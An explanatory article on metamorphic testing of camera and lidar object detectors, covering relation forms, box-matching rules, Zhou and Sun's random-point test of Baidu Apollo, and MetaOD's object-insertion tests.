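# Metamorphic relations for object detection and lidar point-cloud perception

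## Testing a detector when nobody knows the right answer

Metamorphic testing is a method for finding faults in software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester runs a program on one input, changes that input in a known way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs relate as they should. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for ordinary programs such as searches and route finders. In the late 2010s researchers began to apply it to neural networks for driving, including object detectors, which turn a camera image or a laser scan into a list of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a vehicle.

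### What a detector takes in and returns

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, describe the usual driving system as a chain of four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. Detectors sit in the perception module, and the planning module works from what they report. (Some newer systems replace the chain with a single network that goes straight from sensor data to control commands.)

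A camera detector takes in an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a position, a width and height in pixels, a class such as "car", and a confidence score. A lidar detector takes in a point cloud and returns three-dimensional boxes, each with a centre, a length, width and height, and a heading. The lidar sends out laser pulses and measures their reflections, and each sweep produces a set of 3D points with reflected intensities. The lidar used to record *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, makes 20 sweeps a second and returns up to 1.4 million points a second, or about 70,000 per sweep.

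### Why labels are a poor oracle

An oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output for a given input is correct. For a detector, the standard oracle is a person who looks at the frame and draws the right boxes by hand. This takes a long time because there are so many boxes to draw. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports an average of 7.4 seconds per 2D box on photographs with a fast drawing technique, against a median of 42 seconds in an older project. 3D boxes took longer, at least at first. *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation* (2018) puts the only earlier published scheme at roughly 114 seconds per box, and reduces this to between 3.7 and 6 seconds by having an existing detector do part of the work.

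A labelled nuScenes frame holds 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians on average. Caesar and colleagues labelled only two frames per second, having found that boxes in between could be interpolated. At that rate, an hour of driving has 7,200 frames to label and about 194,000 boxes, which would take some 324 hours at six seconds per box. *ReDrive* (2026) lists a dataset from NVIDIA with about 1,700 hours of driving. If its traffic were as dense as in nuScenes, labelling it would take more than half a million hours.

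Software can produce the labels instead, as it did for the 120 hours of sensor data in nuPlan, another dataset on that list. The detector is then tested against labels that contain another program's mistakes. Those mistakes can be large. Ma, Hua and Kong (2025), in *AutoExpert*, tried to label nuScenes automatically from the written guidelines given to human labellers and a few example images, and reached 25.4 out of 100 on average precision (AP), the usual score for detectors.

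Human labels are not exact either. A lidar sweep takes about a tenth of a second, and a car at motorway speed travels 3 metres in that time, but the label places every object at a single instant. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in the datasets they examined, with fast-moving objects the worst affected. These errors changed benchmark scores by more than a new detector typically improves on the previous best.

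The oracle problem arises when an oracle does not exist or is too expensive to use. Perception mostly falls into the second case, because a person can say where the pedestrian is, but not for every frame.

### Checking one output against another

Testers can't check a program that finds the shortest route between two places on a large map by listing every route, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of junctions. But if all the streets are two-way, the shortest route from A to B must be the same length as the shortest route from B to A. If the program returns 7 km for one and 9 km for the other, the tester has found a fault without knowing the true distance.

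In one example from their 1998 report, Chen, Cheung and Yiu put a mistake into a shortest-path program, which made it overwrite its best distance so far with the latest one instead of keeping the smaller. They showed that searching in the opposite direction could expose the mistake. They had noticed that testers usually set aside tests that a program passes, and proposed building new tests from them. The restriction to passed tests was soon dropped. In their review, *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) explain that comparing the outputs of the original and new tests works whether or not the first output was right.

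The rule about the two routes is a metamorphic relation. *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (2026) uses a compact form in which a relation is a pair of a transformation T, which turns a source input x into a follow-up input T(x), and a condition R, which the two outputs must satisfy if the program is correct. For the route finder, T swaps the start and the end, and R requires the two routes to have equal lengths. The general definition in the 2018 review also allows more than two inputs and lets a follow-up input depend on the source output. For example, a tester can pick a junction on the returned route and check that the route lengths from the start to the junction and from the junction to the end add up to the length of the whole route.

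Write D(x) for the set of boxes that a detector returns for x. Almost every relation for detectors then has one of three forms.

One metamorphic relation requires a detector D to return the same detections after a transformation T is applied to the input x, so D(T(x)) = D(x). For example, slightly darkening a photograph of a street doesn't change which cars are in it, so the detector should find the same ones. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) also uses this relation when T inserts a new object, by removing that object's box from the second output before comparing the two.

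When a transformation T moves the objects in an image x, the boxes from detector D should move with them. This relation is D(T(x)) = g(D(x)), where g does to the boxes what T did to the image. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) uses it with rotations and left-right flips. In an image W pixels wide, a box of width w whose left edge is at a must have its left edge at W − a − w after a flip. *DeepRoad* (2018), a paper on testing steering networks, gives the same equation for programs in general. The equation also covers transformations that should leave the detections unchanged, in which case g does nothing.

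**The old detections form a subset of the new ones**, written D(x) ⊆ D(T(x)). Database testers use the same relation when they check that a search for "red or blue" returns every row that a search for "red" returned. In perception, it suits changes that add something to a scene and should remove nothing, such as the stray lidar points that testers added away from the road in scans for Baidu's driving software, Apollo. It is weaker than equality because it allows extra boxes in the second output. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes the reverse relation, in which the follow-up output must be a subset of the source output.

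### When two sets of boxes count as the same

Much of the early work on driving tested networks whose outputs are easier to compare than a detector's. *DeepTest* (2017) tests networks that map a camera image to a steering angle, and its basic relation is that the angle should hardly change when the tester blurs the image or adds rain. The output is one number, so the tester can subtract one angle from the other and only has to choose a tolerance that limits false alarms without missing real faults. *DeepTest* allows the squared error after the change to reach λ times the network's mean squared error on the original images, where the tester chooses λ. Both errors are measured against human labels, so this version of the test needs labelled data.

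A detector returns a variable number of boxes in no particular order, so comparing two outputs requires a rule for matching the boxes in one to those in the other. The rule can't require boxes to be identical because, as Wang points out, they shift slightly from one prediction to the next. A usable matching rule has four parts.

The overlap comes first. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together, so it runs from 0 for disjoint boxes to 1 for identical ones. A common threshold for a match is 0.5. The measure is much harsher on small objects than on large ones. If a box of width w shifts sideways by s pixels and keeps its size, the two positions share a width of w − s and together cover w + s, so

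IoU = (w − s) / (w + s).

If a box shifts sideways by 2 pixels, its intersection over union (IoU) with the original is 8/12, or 0.67, for a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 98/102, or 0.96, for a nearby car 100 pixels wide. With the threshold at 0.7, that shift counts as a violation for the pedestrian but not for the car. With the threshold at 0.5, a box can shift by a third of its width before the match fails, which is about 3 pixels for the pedestrian and 33 for the car. Caesar and colleagues dropped IoU from the nuScenes benchmark partly because a pedestrian or bicycle detected with a small position error can have no overlap with the true box. They instead match boxes whose centres lie within a set distance on the ground, and average the score over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

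The tester also has to specify whether a box counts as the same detection if it stays in place but its class label changes from "cyclist" to "pedestrian".

The confidence cut-off can also make a small change look large. Detectors produce many weak candidates, and users discard those below some score. If the cut-off is 0.5 and a car's score slips from 0.51 to 0.49, the car disappears from the output, although very little has changed inside the network. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts changes in confidence and in box position into four grades, from minor to large, and counts only the upper two as violations. It sensibly recommends that experts set the limits for each application, but this means that violation counts from two studies are seldom comparable.

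The last step is to assign boxes in the source output to boxes in the follow-up output. If the source output has two pedestrians side by side and the follow-up output has one box between them, a rule that lets one box match several others can pair both pedestrians with that box and miss the lost detection. Most rules therefore allow each box only one partner. For crowds, where many pairings are possible, *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) recommends an optimiser such as the Hungarian algorithm, which picks the set of pairs with the smallest total distance.

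Wang combines all of this into one score, average precision (AP). The source detections are treated as the correct answer, and the follow-up detections must score 100% against them. To compute AP for one class, one goes down the list of detections from most to least confident, noting at each step the precision (the share of detections so far that match a true box) and the recall (the share of true boxes found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and its average over the classes is mAP. This test is stricter about lost boxes than extra ones. A single lost box keeps recall below 100% and fails the test, but an extra box leaves AP at 100% if it ranks below all the correct ones of its class.

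The remaining unmatched boxes fall into three types of error, which *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the testing tool MultiTest, defines by overlap. A missed object is a true box that no detection overlaps, a false detection is one that overlaps no true box, and a localisation error is a detection that overlaps a true box with an IoU above 0 but no higher than 0.5. Wang adds wrong classes as a further type, but the failures in that study, when checked manually, were all missed objects or false detections.

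### What a violation proves, and what a pass does not

If the relation is valid and the outputs break it, at least one of them is wrong, but someone has to inspect them to find out which. When a box vanishes from the follow-up output, the detector may have missed a real car there, or it may have reported a nonexistent car in the source image and happened to omit it from the follow-up.

Two boxes can both count as correct and still violate the metamorphic relation, because the matching rule tolerates some error in position. Suppose a car is 100 pixels wide, the source box is 30 pixels too far left, and the follow-up box is 30 pixels too far right. Each box has an IoU of 0.54 with the true position, which counts as correct at the usual threshold, but their IoU with each other is only 0.25, which is a violation. A careful tester therefore either looks at the size of the disagreement or reserves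 the word "fault" for objects that vanish or appear.

A larger worry is whether the relation was valid for that input. The rule about the two routes follows from what distance means, but "fog does not change which cars are present" is a fact about the street, not the image. In thick enough fog, the car is no longer visible in the image, and a detector is correct to return nothing. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026), which tests neural networks that stand in for physics simulations, scores each case on how badly the outputs break the relation and on how far the changed input lies outside the range where the relation holds. A violation counts against the program only if it is large and the input is well inside that range. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), people checked 967 violations by hand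 and judged 62% of them to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a flawed change to the input. The percentage will not carry over to driving, but altered images and scans can go wrong in the same way.

Passing a metamorphic test proves far less than failing one. A detector that always returns an empty list satisfies all three forms of relation on every input, yet it misses every pedestrian. Its output stays the same when the image darkens, flipping an empty set of boxes gives an empty set, and the empty set is a subset of every set. Milder versions of this problem are common enough to matter. Missing the same dark-clothed pedestrian in both images violates no relation. A detector with a high confidence cut-off reports only the easy objects, which tend to survive small changes, so it can show fewer violations than a better detector that also attempts the hard ones. A violation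 rate therefore means little without the AP on some labelled data, or at least the number of source detections.

Using more relations helps, up to a point. Chen, Kuo and colleagues cite an experiment on six programs in which three to six sufficiently different relations per program exposed at least 90% of the faults that a perfect oracle could have detected. They also criticize most such experiments for using small or medium-sized programs. There is no reason to expect the figure to hold for a neural network, whose errors are not located in a particular line of code. In the language-model study, tests with labels found more faults overall than the relations did, but the relations needed no labels and found some faults that the labelled tests missed.

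## Random lidar points that hid obstacles from Baidu Apollo

An early metamorphic test of lidar perception applied the subset relation to Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese technology company Baidu. In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) added random points away from the road to recorded lidar scans and found that Apollo reported fewer obstacles on the road in up to a third of the scans. They wanted to test software that controlled real vehicles, unlike the steering networks tested in *DeepTest*.

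### From point cloud to tracked obstacle

Apollo's lidar software of the time had five stages, which Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes in some detail.

Apollo first applies a map filter to the lidar points. It looks up the roads and junctions around the vehicle in a high-resolution map and lays a grid of 25-centimetre cells over them, reaching 70 metres from the lidar in each direction. It marks each cell as inside or outside the region of interest, and a point belongs to the region if its cell does, so a bin on the pavement is outside. *Perception LiDAR Obstacles HD Map RoI Filter* (Xie, 2019) shows from the code that this check uses only a point's x and y coordinates, which means that a leaf three metres above the road is inside the region.

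Segmentation comes next, in which a neural network works out which parts of the scan belong to obstacles. Its input is another grid, of 512 by 512 cells, which reaches 60 metres in each direction, so a cell is about 23 centimetres wide. Apollo computes eight numbers for each cell:

- the height of its highest point and the mean height of all its points
- the intensity of the highest point and the mean intensity
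- the number of points
- the cell's direction and distance from the lidar
- whether the cell holds any points at all

For every cell, the network then predicts the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle (its "objectness"), an offset that points to the obstacle's centre, a confidence score, the obstacle's height, and a probability for each class. Apollo drops the cells with objectness below 0.5 and groups the rest into candidate obstacles by following their offsets. It discards a candidate if its average confidence is below 0.1 or it has fewer than three points.

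The box builder draws a box around each remaining group. A lidar often hits only one or two sides of a car, so the builder tries each edge of the group's outline as a side of the box and keeps the box with the smallest area.

The last two stages combine information across scans. A tracker matches obstacles in the new scan to those from earlier scans and estimates their speed, and a "type fusion" step smooths each obstacle's class over time, so that a cyclist isn't labeled a pedestrian for a single scan.

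Zhou and Sun tested the map filter, the segmentation and the box builder together. They left out the tracker and type fusion because they considered the other three stages the most critical and fundamental.

### The relation and the experiment

The test starts with a scan A and creates A′ by adding a small number of points at random places outside the region of interest. Apollo reports a set of obstacles O for A and O′ for A′. The relation is O ⊆ O′, meaning that every obstacle Apollo found in A must also be found in A′. Zhou and Sun based this on Baidu's description of the map filter, which is supposed to remove everything outside the region. As an extreme example, they wrote that an insect 100 metres away should not interfere with the detection of a pedestrian in front of the vehicle.

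The same reasoning supports the stricter relation O = O′, because points that the filter discards shouldn't create obstacles either. The subset relation detects only lost obstacles.

The scans came from a public demonstration file that Baidu's engineers recorded on 6 September 2017 with a Velodyne HDL-64E, a roof-mounted lidar with a range of up to 120 metres. Zhou and Sun drew 1,000 scans at random and ran Apollo on each. They then added n points to each scan outside the region of interest and ran Apollo again. They gave each point a random height between the lowest and highest points in the scan and chose its intensity in a similar way. They did this for n = 10, 100 and 1,000, drawing new scans each time, for a total of 6,000 runs.

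Feeding random data to a program is called fuzzing. Testers who do it usually look only for crashes, because they can't tell whether an ordinary output is right. The relation let Zhou and Sun catch wrong outputs too.

| Points added | Share of a 100,000-point scan | Scans with fewer obstacles afterwards | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 27 of 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 121 of 1,000 | 12.1% |
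| 1,000 | 1% | 335 of 1,000 | 33.5% |

Apollo sorted obstacles into cars, pedestrians, cyclists and "unknown", and Zhou and Sun found violations in all four classes. The violation rate was highest for cars, followed by pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects. Apollo no longer detected three cars inside the region after Zhou and Sun added 1,000 points to one scan, and it missed a pedestrian in another scan after they added only ten.

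Zhou and Sun reported the problem to the Apollo team on 10 March 2018, as issue 3341 on the project's GitHub page. Eight days later, a test car from Uber, which ran different software, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety board cited Uber and a distracted backup driver for the crash, iTnews reported in 2019. On 19 March, the Apollo team acknowledged that "It might happen" and suggested fine-tuning the models with data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing scans to the training data. The reply, as Zhou and Sun quote it, doesn't include a cause for the error. They took it as confirmation of the error and pointed out that their own failing scans could serve as the altered copies.

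### Counting obstacles instead of matching them

Zhou and Sun compared the number of obstacles in the two outputs and recorded a violation when the second number was smaller, because checking the subset relation itself would have required a rule for matching boxes. Every violation they recorded does break the relation, since O can't be a subset of a smaller set. But this method misses some violations. If Apollo stops detecting a pedestrian and reports a nonexistent car in the same scan, the total stays the same and the scan passes. The real violation rates are therefore at least as high as the published ones, and probably higher.

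This addresses the concern that the shortcut exaggerated the number of violations, but it doesn't show that Apollo missed a real person or car each time. If two pedestrians are walking side by side, for example, a slight change in the predicted offsets could turn two boxes into one, because Apollo joins groups of cells whose centres are adjacent. The count would fall by one, but Apollo would still report an obstacle in the right place. Zhou and Sun also had no labels and describe no check against camera images, so some of the lost obstacles may never have existed.

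At least one output is wrong in each of these cases. Still, it is safer to read the 33.5% as a sign that Apollo's output is unstable than as the probability that the car would fail to detect an obstacle, which is how Zhou and Sun read it.

The ranking of the classes is weaker evidence than the totals. If Apollo keeps a car's box but changes its class to "unknown", the number of cars falls even though Apollo still detects the obstacle. Most streets also have more cars than cyclists, which could produce the ranking even if the random points were no more likely to hide a car than any other obstacle.

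### How much would change with no added points?

Apollo runs its network on a graphics processor, which can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next and so change the last digits of the result. This rarely matters, but an obstacle whose cells have an objectness very close to 0.5 could be detected in one run and missed in the next. To measure the effect, a tester would run each unmodified scan twice and count the differences.

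Zhou and Sun report no such control. Their 6,000 runs consisted of 3,000 source scans and 3,000 follow-up scans. (Since they drew all three sets from one recording, some scans may have come up more than once. Comparing the source outputs for those would have provided the control for free.)

The trend in the violation rates is the best defence of the result. Run-to-run variation doesn't depend on how many points a tester adds, so on its own it would give roughly the same rate in each series. Instead, the rate rises from 2.7% with ten added points to 33.5% with 1,000. Variation can therefore explain about three percentage points at most, and the added points must have caused nearly all the violations in the 1,000-point series. However, variation could in principle explain all 27 violations in the ten-point series, including the study's most alarming example, a pedestrian who disappeared after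 ten points were added.

The rate also rises more slowly than it would if each added point had the same independent chance of removing an obstacle. In that case, the rate for n points would be 1 − (1 − 0.027)^(n/10), which gives 24% for 100 points and 94% for 1,000. Zhou and Sun found about half that rate for 100 points and about a third of it for 1,000.

Perhaps most obstacles are detected securely, and a few are so close to a threshold that almost any disturbance removes them. Alternatively, the larger numbers of points may also have created false detections, which would hide losses from a test that only counts obstacles. Run-to-run variation in the ten-point series would have a similar effect, because it would inflate the figure on which the other two predictions are based. Running each scan a few times, with the points in different places each time, would help distinguish these explanations.

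### How a filtered-out point could matter

If the map filter removes everything outside the region of interest, points added there shouldn't affect obstacle detection. Zhou and Sun don't explain how the added points hid obstacles.

The likely explanation is the segmentation stage's `use_full_cloud` option, which Apollo's list of settings gives as true by default. With this value, Apollo computes the eight numbers for each cell from all the points in the original scan, including those outside the region. Those points are still available because the filter, in the code that Xie goes through, copies the points inside the region into a second point cloud and leaves the original unchanged.

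Suppose a stray point lands in an empty cell next to the road, three metres up. The cell's point count goes from 0 to 1, its heights jump to three metres, and Apollo marks it as occupied. The network's first layer combines each cell with its neighbours, and each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results. The network also lowers the grid's resolution as it goes, so each value comes to depend on a larger and larger patch of ground. According to *LiDAR point-cloud processing based on projection methods* (2020), this part of the network has 15 convolutional layers. By the last one, a change beside the road can alter the predictions for cells on the road. A distant pedestrian may cover only a handful of cells, and if their objectness is barely above 0.5, a small drop is enough for Apollo to discard them all.

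*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao et al., 2019) describes the same pipeline differently. It says that only the points that pass the filter go into the network's grid. If so, the added points had no obvious way to reach the network, and it is hard to see why more points would lead to more violations. The default setting fits the results better. Documentation from Autoware, another open-source driving system, weakly supports the same explanation. Its *lidar_apollo_segmentation_tvm_nodes* page covers a version of Apollo's network that has no region filter, and warns that performance may suffer without one.

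A tester could settle this by setting `use_full_cloud` to false and repeating the experiment. The violations should then fall to the level that run-to-run variation alone produces. Zhou and Sun do not report trying this.

The network's grid ends 60 metres from the lidar in each direction, so the insect 100 metres away would fall outside it and could not make the network miss an obstacle. Zhou and Sun don't state how far out they scattered their points. If they spread them evenly over the ground up to the lidar's full range of 120 metres, only about a third landed on the grid, and the ten-point series tested the effect of only three or four points.

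If the default setting explains the violation, the violation may not be a fault. Zhou and Sun took the relation from a description of the filter, but with the default setting, Apollo's designers never meant the network to ignore what lies beside the road. Buildings and trees may even help it interpret the road. Han (2023) warns about this kind of case in *Testing and Understanding the Robustness of Autonomous Driving Software*, a thesis on random traffic scenarios: when software under fuzzing surprises the tester, the cause may be a complex design that the tester doesn't fully understand.

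The filter may have worked exactly as intended. If so, the fault is a weakness in the trained network and not a mistake in the filter's code, and Baidu's suggestion of more varied training data makes sense for a weakness of that kind. The relation is valid even without support from Baidu's documentation, because a speck beside the road has no bearing on whether a pedestrian is standing in the road, however the software uses the surroundings.

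### Whether a real lidar would return such points

Lidars sometimes return points where there is no solid object. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) models strong sunlight, one of its lidar disturbances, as background noise and spurious returns. People can also create false points on purpose. Cao and colleagues did so by firing a laser at a lidar in time with the lidar's own pulses.

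Zhou and Sun's points can appear where no real reflection could. A lidar sends its pulses out at fixed angles, and a reflection has to come from somewhere along one of those beams. A point at a random position in space usually lies between beams, and it may also be behind a building, where no pulse could reach it. Zhou and Sun also added points without removing any, whereas a real speck of dust blocks some of the light that would have reached the object behind it.

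This probably matters very little to the network for points between beams. The HDL-64E has 64 beams spread over 26.8 degrees, so at a distance of 40 metres neighbouring beams are on average about 30 centimetres apart. Moving a random point up or down to the nearest beam would change its height by about 15 centimetres, and the network would get almost the same eight numbers for that cell. This reasoning doesn't apply to points behind walls or far above the highest beam, and Zhou and Sun don't say how many of their points were in such places.

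The pattern as a whole is harder to defend as realistic. Ten stray points in a scan of 100,000 seem plausible. A thousand isolated points in the air suggest rain, snow or dust, which would also produce points over the road. Zhou and Sun had a good reason to keep their points outside the region, because points on the road might really hide an obstacle or look like one, and the relation might then no longer hold. An attacker with a laser couldn't easily reproduce the pattern either. Cao and colleagues could place false points only within a slice about 8 degrees wide, while Zhou and Sun scattered theirs around the vehicle.

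Cao and colleagues tried to make Apollo report a nonexistent obstacle about five metres in front of the vehicle. They first tried patterns of false points from earlier work, such as a fake wall, but none produced an obstacle. They succeeded only after using their knowledge of the network to calculate where the points should go, which raised the success rate to around 75%. Random points can apparently make Apollo miss a real obstacle, while making it report a false one at a chosen spot takes careful planning. The detection thresholds may explain the difference. To create a false obstacle, an attacker has to push a whole group of cells above 0.5 and give them consistent offsets, but an obstacle that Apollo only just detects can vanish after a slight change in a few cells.

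### From a lost box to a vehicle on the road

Apollo's planning software works from the output of the tracker, which Zhou and Sun left out, rather than from single scans. The tracker keeps a list of known obstacles and predicts each one's next position by assuming that its velocity stays constant. If a pedestrian disappears for one scan and comes back in the next, the tracker can probably carry the old track across the gap, although the number of scans it can bridge is unspecified. Apollo also combines the lidar's obstacles with those from radar, and keeps an obstacle as long as at least one sensor's result for it remains.

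If losses in successive scans were independent, a rate of 33.5% would lead to three losses in a row about 4% of the time, and a rate of 2.7% would do so about twice in 100,000. The figures would be lower for any particular pedestrian, because a scan counts as a violation if any obstacle goes missing.

I doubt that the losses are independent, though. A pedestrian hardly moves in a tenth of a second, so one who is close to the threshold in one scan will usually be close to it in the next, and fresh noise can remove the same person again. Also, if someone steps out from behind a parked van and the network misses them in the first few scans, the tracker has no earlier track to carry forward. Zhou and Sun tested scans one at a time, so their results don't measure how often either problem would occur. Measuring that would require adding new random points to every scan in a continuous recording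 and comparing the tracker's outputs.

Baidu's own cars may not have run this network either. Apollo's documentation describes the published model as a sample for experiments only. Zhou and Sun treated Apollo as the software on board Baidu's vehicles, and they were right that outsiders could download it and build their own cars with it. Baidu's reply didn't dispute the result on these grounds, but Baidu may have had a better-trained version that nobody outside the company could have tested.

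### Later versions of Apollo

Baidu has since replaced the segmentation network as its main lidar detector. Apollo's *Lidar Perception*, which covers version 6.0, names PointPillars as the main detector. Like the segmentation network, PointPillars divides the scan into vertical columns, but it learns which features to extract from the points in each column instead of computing eight predefined values. A second network then predicts boxes and classes from those features.

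Version 7.0 introduced Mask-Pillars, which *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) also describes as Apollo's lidar detector. It adds an attention module, meant to help detect obstacles that return few points because they are far away or partly hidden, and an extra training signal that marks which columns contain obstacles. Baidu borrowed the training signal from segmentation networks because they tend to miss fewer objects. Apollo's *Lidar Perception* reports that version 7.0 raised average precision over all classes from 60.1 to 62.1 on KITTI, a public driving dataset from Germany. Precision for pedestrians fell slightly, from 52.0 to 50.8 in the easiest of three settings, with similar drops in the other two.

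Users of version 7.0 can still switch back to the old network by editing a configuration file, and a model list that appears to belong to a later release of Apollo still includes the segmentation networks for download.

PointPillars and Mask-Pillars also pass information between neighbouring columns through convolutional layers. If Apollo gives them the whole scan, a stray point beside the road could still affect the detection of an obstacle on the road. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Zhou and Sun's test on either detector, so it is unclear whether this happens as often as it did in 2018.

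Several later studies ran similar but not identical tests. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) makes very small changes to scans and includes Apollo's lidar detector among its five subjects. *ADPerf* (2025) also adds random points, but puts them around the obstacles to make the detector report more candidates. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) ran Apollo on simulated scenes for 300 rounds each with lidar alone, the camera alone, and both together. It found weaknesses in Apollo's perception, but its tests change the scene itself and don't isolate the effect of points off the road.

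Researchers have also applied the remedy that Baidu suggested, though not to Apollo in particular. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes one damaged copy of every training scan, using six kinds of damage, including randomly scattered clutter points. Each copy keeps the original's labels, so the detector learns from the start that clutter doesn't change which obstacles are present. The method then measures how sensitive each pair of scans is to the damage and trains the detector on the least sensitive scans first. A tester checking such a detector with Zhou and Sun's relation would need to scatter the points in a new way, since otherwise the test would only repeat the training.

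## Inserting objects into camera images: MetaOD

MetaOD, a tool by Wang and Su, inserts an object, such as a car or person, into a photograph and checks whether the detector still reports everything else as before. Zhou and Sun, by contrast, added stray points that belonged to no object. Wang and Su described MetaOD in the 2019 preprint *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* and presented it at the 2020 ASE software engineering conference. They designed it for camera detectors in general, though their example of a failure is a self-driving car that misses a pedestrian. Gao and colleagues later used it as a baseline for MultiTest.

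### How MetaOD makes an image and judges the result

MetaOD first builds a pool of objects to insert. It uses a segmentation network, which marks the pixels belonging to each object, to cut objects out of existing photographs, and keeps the good cut-outs. For each photograph, it then selects cut-outs that suit the background so that the result looks natural.

The next step is to decide where to paste the cut-out. Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues, who extended MetaOD in *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, describe this step as a search. The tool picks an object already in the photograph, places the cut-out far from it, and moves the cut-out towards the edge of that object's box to find positions that break the relation. Wang and Su adapted this search from delta debugging, in which a programmer keeps cutting down a failing input to find the part that causes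 the failure.

The detector then runs on both images. The relation is

D(x ⊕ o) ∖ {b_o} = D(x),

where x ⊕ o is the photograph x with the object o pasted into it, and b_o is the detector's box for o. The tester knows where o is, so finding and removing its box is usually easy.

Wang and Su require an AP of 100%, so a photograph of 20 objects fails if a single box goes missing. The failure rate per image therefore depends partly on how many objects the images contain. If a pasted object had an independent 1% chance of disrupting the detection of each existing object, 18% of photographs with 20 objects would fail, compared with 1% of photographs with one object.

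The relation doesn't require the detector to find the inserted object. If the detector misses it, there is no b_o to remove, so a detector could miss every inserted pedestrian and still pass.

### Tens of thousands of failures

Wang and Su tested four commercial detection services, like those Amazon and Google sell, and four pretrained models from Google's TensorFlow library. They found tens of thousands of detection failures.

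That total is hard to convert into an estimate of risk, because MetaOD can make as many images as the tester wants and searches for positions that cause failures. If each position had a 3% chance of breaking the relation, trying five positions per photograph would produce at least one failure in 14% of photographs. The total is good evidence that such failures are easy to find in commercial products, but it doesn't measure how often a car that happens to stop beside a pedestrian would make the detector miss the pedestrian.

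Wang and Su also retrained a model on the images that had caused failures, and its mAP rose from 9.3 to 10.5, a 13% gain from a very low start. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) lists five models from the same library with scores between 21 and 43 on COCO, a large set of labelled everyday photographs, though scores from different test sets aren't strictly comparable. A weak model can improve a lot with almost any additional training, so the result is weak evidence of how much the same images would help a good detector.

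### How a pasted object can erase its neighbour

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied this effect before MetaOD. They pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room and moved it around. The detector missed the elephant in some positions and labeled it a chair in one. A cup and a book elsewhere in the room also disappeared from the output for several of the elephant's positions, even when the elephant didn't touch them.

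To measure the effect, they took 29 images and slid an object across each one in steps of five pixels. They matched the boxes before and after, allowing only pairs of the same class, and computed

S = (sum of the IoUs of the matched pairs) / max(n′ − 1, n),

where n is the number of original detections and n′ is the number after the insertion. The "− 1" allows for the box around the new object. A placement counts as affected if S falls below a threshold.

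| Placements included | S below 0.5 | S below 0.7 | S below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% |
| No original box more than 20% covered | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% |
| No original box covered at all | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% |

A threshold of 0.5 is lenient. If one of an image's five detections disappears and the others stay exactly the same, S is 0.8, so the image is counted only in the last column. But that column also includes images in which nothing disappeared and the boxes shifted slightly. For images with a handful of objects, the inserted object probably makes an object it doesn't cover disappear in between 4.5% and 9% of placements.

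The difference between the first row and the last is mostly real occlusion, where the pasted object hides the neighbour. If a pasted van covers a cyclist completely, the detector is right to stop reporting the cyclist, and the violation is a defect of the test. Partial cover is harder to judge. Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate the fraction of the original box that is covered, so the tester can set a limit, such as the 20% in the table. This fraction is only approximate because the boxes are rectangles, and a pasted cyclist's box can overlap a pedestrian's without the cyclist hiding any of the pedestrian.

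Non-maximum suppression can also remove a neighbouring object's box. A detector typically proposes several overlapping boxes for each object, and this step is meant to reduce them to one. Within each class, it keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold. It repeats this with the boxes not yet kept or deleted until none are left.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a tester pastes in a car whose box overlaps a real car's box with an IoU of 0.55. If the pasted car scores 0.9 and the real one 0.8, the detector keeps the pasted car and deletes the real one as a duplicate, even though the network recognised both. Two equally high boxes, each 100 pixels wide, have this IoU when one is shifted 29 pixels sideways from the other, since 71/129 = 0.55.

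This can happen only if the pasted box covers more than half of the real car's box. The share it covers is always at least as large as the two boxes' IoU, because the real box is never larger than the two boxes combined. A tester who forbids overlapping boxes therefore rules out this kind of deletion.

Suppression can still affect an object that the pasted one doesn't touch, through a chain of overlapping boxes. Suppose three cars are parked in a row and seen at an angle, so that their boxes, each 100 pixels wide, start at 0, 29 and 58 pixels. Each box has an IoU of 0.55 with the next, while the first and third have an IoU of 0.27. Their scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The detector keeps the first box and deletes the second. It also keeps the third, because only the second could have deleted it, and the second is already gone.

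The tester then pastes a pedestrian over the leftmost 20 pixels of the first car, and that car's score drops to 0.6. The second car now has the highest score, so the detector keeps it and deletes the other two. The third car is no longer detected, although its part of the image did not change.

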